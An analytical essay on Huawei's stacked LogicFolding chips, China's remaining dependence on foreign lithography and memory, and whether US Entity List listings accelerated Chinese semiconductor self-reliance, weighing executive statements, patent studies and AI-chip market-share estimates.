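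LogicFolding is the most concrete part. Huawei splits a circuit between two chips, or dies, and bonds them face to face with copper contacts, so a signal can cross to the other die instead of travelling a long way sideways through a single layer of silicon. The contacts have to be extremely fine for this to help. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports that Huawei needed them less than 2 micrometres apart, with an alignment error below half a micrometre.

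He published results in July for the first such chip, later sold as the Kirin 9050 Pro. It had 55% more transistors per square millimetre than the Kirin 9030 Pro and used 41% less power for the same performance (Deng, 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). He attributed the gains to rearranging the circuits without changing the manufacturing process.

Huawei also said it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips under the Tau law in six years. That figure counts designs and does not measure how many chips Huawei could obtain. Huawei named the law only in 2026, and none of its chips used LogicFolding before that autumn. The figure therefore shows that HiSilicon kept designing chips, but it is weak evidence for the new method.

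Huawei's boldest claim was that its best chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. But Huawei calculates density by adding up the transistors in every layer and dividing by the area of the package's footprint, so a second layer can raise the figure sharply without any transistor getting smaller. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI processor from 2026, and got a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2031 target is 295 million on the same measure, so Huawei could meet it and still be behind AMD's 2026 processor.

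In October, the Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open a Kirin 9050 Pro, and Bùi reports the findings in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die appears to use N+3 and holds most of the computing circuits. The lower die appears to use the older N+2 and holds mainly cache (fast memory) and input-output circuits. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die and take up around 8% of its usable area.

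Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asked how much of its logic Huawei's chip stacks. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei has gone further, because its connections are much denser and individual blocks, such as the main processor core, span both dies. But this first version is still some way from folding a circuit freely in half. Downing also cited a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm would license the patents, which suggests that at least one major competitor sees some value in them.

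Other doubts concern whether Huawei can repeat the trick with more ambitious designs:

- **Design software.** Engineers need new tools to lay out a circuit in three dimensions. He acknowledged this, and TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* treats the quality of China's tools as the biggest unknown.
- **Heat.** Two active layers produce more heat in the same footprint, and it is harder to remove from the layer further from the cooling.
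- **Yield.** Stan (2026), in *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law*, lists yield, the share of chips that work, as another hurdle. If 80% of each die worked and Huawei paired them without testing them first, only 64% of the pairs would work, even with perfect bonding. Testing beforehand helps, and Huawei says spare connections let it repair many faults.

Ren's description of the Tau law was more modest than the 2031 target. In remarks to employees on Huawei's intranet, which state media reported on 24 July 2026, he called it "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege". He said other manufacturers had several paths to choose from and that Huawei was not trying to replace anything. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao 2026) identifies these remarks as his first public endorsement of the law. His description also fits the technical evidence better than talk of a breakthrough, because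 a company with access to the best factories could both stack chips and shrink them.

For AI, Huawei relies more on clusters of chips. In September 2026 it introduced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, the cluster designed for its Ascend 960 chip, and scheduled the Ascend 970 and 980 for 2028 and 2029. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also cites analysts who say Chinese developers still often use American chips to train AI models.

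### What Huawei still needs others to make

In September 2026 Huawei said its new phone chip contained no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). The claim may well be true, but it doesn't cover the machines used to make the chip or the memory that goes with it.

Huawei's most immediate shortage is foundry capacity. "Advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China," Yu told reporters on 29 September, adding that phone chips and Ascend chips compete for it. Earlier that month Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had said that Ascend 950 supply could not meet Chinese demand. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) reports both remarks. Huawei did not name the manufacturer, but most observers assume it is SMIC.

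LogicFolding makes this shortage worse because a chip with two dies needs more silicon wafers. That may be why Huawei has used it sparingly. Of the three main Mate 90 models, only the Pro Max has the fully folded chip, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

The foundry shortage stems from a shortage of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML commercially makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it cannot sell them to China. Yu said Chinese production still relied on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, for which ASML is also the main supplier. China therefore still depended on foreign lithography in 2026, though it could keep using the machines it already had.

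A DUV machine can print lines roughly 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. SMIC reduces the spacing to 32.5 nanometres by depositing thin layers on the sides of the printed lines, using those layers as a new pattern, and repeating the process. Each round halves the spacing but adds steps, cost and chances for error. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could manage at least one more generation this way, with a density close to TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but expect it to take longer and cost more than the last.

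Design software is a smaller problem than it was. Huawei has produced several generations of phone chips while cut off from the leading American tools, which supports Ren's claim in 2025 that nobody could strangle China's software. But Chinese suppliers have not caught up, and analysts warned that breaking American dominance would be far from easy (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*).

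Huawei has only partly replaced foreign memory in its phones. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the Mate 80 Pro, and both Samsung and CXMT memory in the Pro Max. The Samsung chips were a current type, so Huawei was not just using up old stock. CXMT's chips were roughly a generation behind, but Huawei could probably make do with them for phones if it had to.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor to feed it data quickly. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate production, and Washington restricted exports to China in December 2024. Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design but did not say who would manufacture it, so Huawei's remaining dependence on foreign suppliers is hard to measure. Big Fund III's investment in Tuojing Jianke,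 whose bonding machines are meant for this kind of memory, suggests that the state still saw a gap to fill in 2026.

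## Do Chinese officials, firms and analysts think the listings sped up self-reliance, and are they right?

Huawei still cannot get enough chips, yet its executives have thanked the United States for the restrictions. In mid-2026 an interviewer asked Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) how Huawei had come up with LogicFolding. Xu replied that the company would not have done it unless the United States had forced it to, and thanked Washington for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* traces the remark to a Chinese post on the messaging app Weixin. The original source is probably Xu's interview with the chip news site Jiwei, which CGTN (2026) reported on 31 May. Xu is a rotating chairman and deputy chairman of Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor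 industry*, although some headlines implied that he was its permanent chairman.

### The case for the claim

Before the listings, a Chinese phone maker or chip factory had little reason to try a domestic supplier. The foreign product was usually better, and a bad batch could cost far more than the buyer saved. A listing cut the buyer off from the foreign product, so it had to order from a Chinese supplier. That supplier gained revenue and a chance to find faults that only show up in a working factory. Fixing them would make the next version better, so more buyers would try it.

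In 凤凰网财经's *半导体专家俞宗强：西方把中国芯片逼进沙漠，反而会逼出一条新路* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Yu Zongqiang, chairman of the chip-tool company Dongfang Jingyuan, that Chinese products got used only because buyers couldn't get the best ones, which everyone would choose in an open market. Yu called the blockade painful in the short term but good in the long term, comparing China to someone left in a desert who has to find water and grow food. His company sells the kind of equipment that Chinese factories need when they lose foreign suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though he also has direct experience of the market.

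Wang Yong, who directs Peking University's centre for American studies, argued in the newspaper Global Times in November 2026 that export controls may cause Chinese companies difficulty at first but also push China to solve technical problems faster and rebuild its supply chains (环球时报, *限制中国，却让“美国卡住了美国”*, 2026). He was writing about a delayed American licence for equipment at a South Korean company's factory in Dalian, and he treats chip controls as a single policy. Many others who say controls speed up China's progress do the same, which makes the claim harder to test for the Entity List alone.

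A Chinese expert in Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* (2026) is more cautious, crediting a combination of demand, government support and the room that American restrictions opened in the market.

MOFCOM instead stresses the damage. On 4 June 2026, within days of Xu's thanks, its spokesperson He Yongqian said American export controls had "severely harmed the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies" (闫, 2026, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*).

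Both statements can be true, because the harm falls on the company that loses a supplier, while the gain goes largely to the Chinese company that replaces that supplier. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, after it had lost TSMC as a supplier and sold Honor, while its new Chinese suppliers gained a large customer.

China can also become more self-reliant while being worse off overall. Xu came close to saying this at a press session in September 2026, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*. He said China could not keep depending on someone who might sell it a chip today and refuse tomorrow, and that domestic chips were worth having even if they were somewhat less advanced. He was arguing for giving up some quality in return for security, which would make sense even if the listings had done China more harm than good.

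### Chinese voices that stress the cost

In January 2022, an institute at Peking University published a much gloomier analysis of technological competition with the United States, concluding that decoupling would hurt both countries and probably China more. The report disappeared from the institute's website within days. Optimists can clearly publish more freely in China than pessimists, so the fact that the Chinese press nearly all agrees on this subject is weak evidence.

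Some criticism still appears, particularly from people in the industry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List, so he was complaining about the country-wide controls.

Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, told 顾 (2026), in *一个参与创办中芯国际的人，重新审视中国AI造芯热*, that perhaps only two or three of China's current AI chip start-ups would survive five years. He said investors can take an unprofitable chip company public, but going public doesn't necessarily give it a lasting advantage. If he is right, part of what now looks like self-reliance comes from companies that won't last.

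Companies tend to be more specific about the damage when they address shareholders. SMIC told investors in December 2020 that its listing would do no major short-term harm to its operations or finances, but would seriously affect research and new capacity at 10 nanometres and below. Cambricon, an AI-chip designer that BIS listed in December 2022, has warned in its annual reports that the listing puts its supply chain at risk. Zhipu said in January 2025 that its listing would have no substantial effect on its business, but its prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale a year later included the Entity List among the risks to investors.

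Securities law explains much of this difference. A company that hides a known risk may have to answer to regulators and shareholders, so its lawyers have good reason to disclose every plausible danger. When companies speak to state media, they have reason to sound upbeat, because the government is a customer, a regulator and often a shareholder, and because optimism helps morale. He Tingbo told People's Daily in May 2026 that outside restrictions had set "very harsh constraints" but had also given Huawei's staff "a purer motivation", according to SMM's *He Tingbo* (2026).

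State media may also have been addressing Washington. Days before President Trump's visit that month, state television showed a Huawei chip laboratory that the public had never seen. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) interpreted the broadcast as a message to the Americans that their controls had strengthened Huawei's position in China.

Neither kind of statement is a neutral measurement, but SMIC's warning can at least be compared with what happened. The company was making 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei by 2023, so the listing did not stop its advanced work, though it may well have made that work slower and more expensive.

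### Did listed firms innovate more?

Economists have tried to test whether the listings sped up self-reliance by comparing listed firms with similar unlisted ones. They usually measure how much the listed firms' patenting changed after the listing and subtract the change at the unlisted firms over the same period. Suppose both groups start with 100 patents a year, and the listed group increases to 130 while the unlisted group increases to 140. The estimated effect of the listing is then minus 10 patents a year, even though the listed firms are patenting more than before.

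*Technological Decoupling?* (2024), by World Bank economists, found that American restrictions reduced both the number and the quality of patents at the targeted Chinese firms. Some Chinese-language studies instead find that listed companies filed more patents. A 2025 working paper by Wang, Li and Wang also concludes that geopolitical tensions sped up Chinese firms' use of science, though those tensions include much more than the Entity List.

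There are several reasons to be careful with the positive results:

- Chinese firms can file more patents to please officials or qualify for subsidies, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better technology.
- BIS does not choose firms at random. It tends to pick those that are already advancing quickly, and they might have pulled ahead of the comparison group anyway.

Another problem, which affects results in both directions, is that the listings also changed how unlisted firms behaved. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that once export controls hit an American supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier became more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, including some that the controls did not target. Those untargeted firms then also had a reason to look for Chinese suppliers, so they are a poor guide to what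 would have happened without the listings.

These studies also look mainly at the firms that lost their suppliers. The strongest version of the claim is that the gains went to the Chinese companies that replaced those suppliers, and many of these replacements were not on the Entity List. Listed firms could have patented less while their new suppliers improved rapidly. A better test would compare Chinese suppliers with listed customers to those without.

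### The science behind Chinese patents

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) examines where the scientific ideas in Chinese patents come from. Chen and Esposito translated into English the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million invention patents that Chinese inventors had filed in China, and searched them for scientific phrases that had appeared in earlier research papers. This linked 6.4 million of the patents to 38 million papers. They divided the credit for each phrase among the countries whose researchers had published papers containing it.

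The share from papers produced in China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. The result was similar for papers in leading journals and for Chinese patents that inventors had also filed in the United States. By 2025 Chinese papers also led in semiconductors and AI, although American papers still had a small lead in high-performance computing.

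The weakness of this measure is that a country gets credit for publishing papers that contain a phrase, even if the phrase originated elsewhere. China now publishes so many papers that its share would rise even if its scientists mostly repeated foreign ideas. Chen and Esposito therefore also recorded where each phrase first appeared. For ideas more than ten years old, 41% came from the United States and 3% from China. For newer ideas, the Chinese share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025.

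This is good evidence that Chinese inventors depend less on American science than they used to, but almost no evidence on whether the listings caused the change, which began in 2000, nineteen years before BIS listed Huawei. The crossing in 2021 is weak evidence of an effect because the two lines had already been converging for twenty years. To support the claim that the listings sped up self-reliance, the Chinese share would have to rise faster after 2019 than its earlier trend implied, and more so in the fields that the listings hit hardest. Even then, the 2022 controls and other policies could also explain the faster rise.

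The Entity List is also a fairly indirect way to affect this measure, because it does not stop Chinese scientists from reading published American research.

### How Nvidia lost its Chinese market

Supporters of the claim often point to AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% early in President Biden's term to 50%, the German broadcaster DW reported. Huang called the export controls a failure, though Nvidia stood to gain if they were relaxed.

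Later estimates come from two research firms, IDC and TrendForce. OKdiario's *Washington tried to slow China's chips* (2026) and a Chinese commentary, 华商韬略's *疯了！美国又猛推华为一把* (2026), report IDC's figures. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports TrendForce's.

| Period | Estimate | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IDC, chips shipped | Nvidia 55% | – |
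| 2025 | TrendForce, AI servers | All foreign suppliers 34% | 66% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, chips shipped | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |
| 2026, forecast | TrendForce, AI servers | All foreign suppliers 21% | 79% |

TrendForce's 79% for 2026 consists of 56% for domestic chip suppliers and 23% for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. TrendForce and IDC agree about the direction of change but disagree considerably about the level. For 2025, IDC gave Nvidia alone a much larger share than TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers combined, perhaps because they were counting different things.

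Xu went further in September 2026, saying that, based on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend "should" already have overtaken Nvidia in China. He admitted that Nvidia's share was very hard to measure. IDC's estimate still put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, so Xu's claim may be true of later months but is unproven. None of these estimates would count the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented in South-East Asian data centres, a practice that 华商韬略 describes as a main way around the controls.

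The timing weakens the case that the Entity List sped up self-reliance. Nvidia still had almost the whole market about two years after BIS listed Huawei. The listing may even have protected Nvidia for a while, because it cut Huawei off from TSMC, the best available manufacturer for a rival chip. Nvidia's share began to fall steeply only after the country-wide controls of October 2022, which apply whether or not a buyer is listed.

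In 2026 Beijing turned down Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, though American policy had helped to give it a motive. Chinese officials began to steer companies towards domestic chips after Washington banned sales of the H20 in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Washington later allowed exports of the H200, a much better chip. But on 22 April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that China had not bought any because it wanted to direct investment to its own industry, as 观察者网's *芯片问题未随这对表亲上主桌，中国内功更强了* (2026) reported. Nvidia has since shipped small quantities, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

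### What would have happened without the listings?

China had reasons to build its own chip industry long before 2019. In 2014 its companies got 90% of their chips from factories abroad, which already worried the State Council, according to Tobin's *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (2026). Georgetown University's *China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy and the American and Western Response* (2026) puts state spending on the chip supply chain over the past decade at about $100 billion.

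Some of the evidence that China was responding to American pressure is also weaker than it looks. *从“四连冠”看中国“芯”的攀登* (孙, 2026) calls a doubling of investment in chipmaking equipment in 2025 a direct response to the foreign blockade. But the figures include Taiwan, home of TSMC, so they don't reliably measure the mainland's self-reliance. Big Fund III had also launched on the mainland the year before, and officials there were telling chipmakers to buy Chinese machines.

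Demand has also helped Chinese chipmakers. SMIC's profit rose 262% in the second quarter of 2026, and its co-chief executive attributed the growth to AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). AI chips are scarce worldwide, so Chinese factories would probably have had plenty of orders even without the listings.

The Entity List's own effect is easiest to see in ordinary components, which Huawei's listing covers and the country-wide controls do not. The listing probably sped up Huawei's switch to Chinese versions of these parts. If Huawei replaced an American radio component in a phone with a Chinese one, the 2022 controls are unlikely to be the reason. State money may have helped the Chinese supplier develop the part, but it does not explain why Huawei would switch so quickly from a supplier it already trusted. Ren's figure of 13,000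 replaced components, however imprecise, is therefore better evidence that the listings sped up self-reliance than Ascend's market share is.

The argument that the listings sped up self-reliance is weaker for AI chips. 华商韬略 argues that without the American blockade Huawei itself would probably still be using Nvidia's chips. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's history. In 徐 (2026), *华为轮值董事长罕见在美国《时代》杂志刊文*, a Chinese translation of an essay he wrote for *TIME*, Xu says that Huawei's central research laboratory began studying AI in 2016 and that Ascend grew out of the same laboratory. Huawei was therefore building a rival to Nvidia before the listing, and it could probably have built a better one with continued access to TSMC.

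Without the listing, SMIC would probably have been worse off, because Huawei would have had little reason to give its most demanding designs to a Chinese factory while TSMC could make them. The listing therefore seems to have held back Huawei's chips while helping the factories that now make them. Whether that counts as faster self-reliance depends on whether it is judged more by where chips are made or by how good they are.

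Market shares cannot show whether the listings sped up self-reliance, because a country can reduce its dependence on imports without any technical progress. If Chinese suppliers sell 40 chips and foreign suppliers' sales fall from 60 to 10, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 80%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before, the chips are no better, and buyers get half as many in total. The real Chinese market has grown, and Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026 by IDC's count, so the loss of foreign sales does not explain all of the gain in Chinese suppliers' share. But some of it certainly came from Nvidia's absence.

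The technical gap has closed much less than the change in market share suggests. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar stage. In May 2026, Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the gap between TSMC and the Huawei-SMIC partnership at about five years. SMIC has advanced a great deal since its listing, but so has TSMC. The separate ban on ASML's EUV machines has also held SMIC back, so the lag is not due to the Entity List alone.

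Output is even further behind. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.
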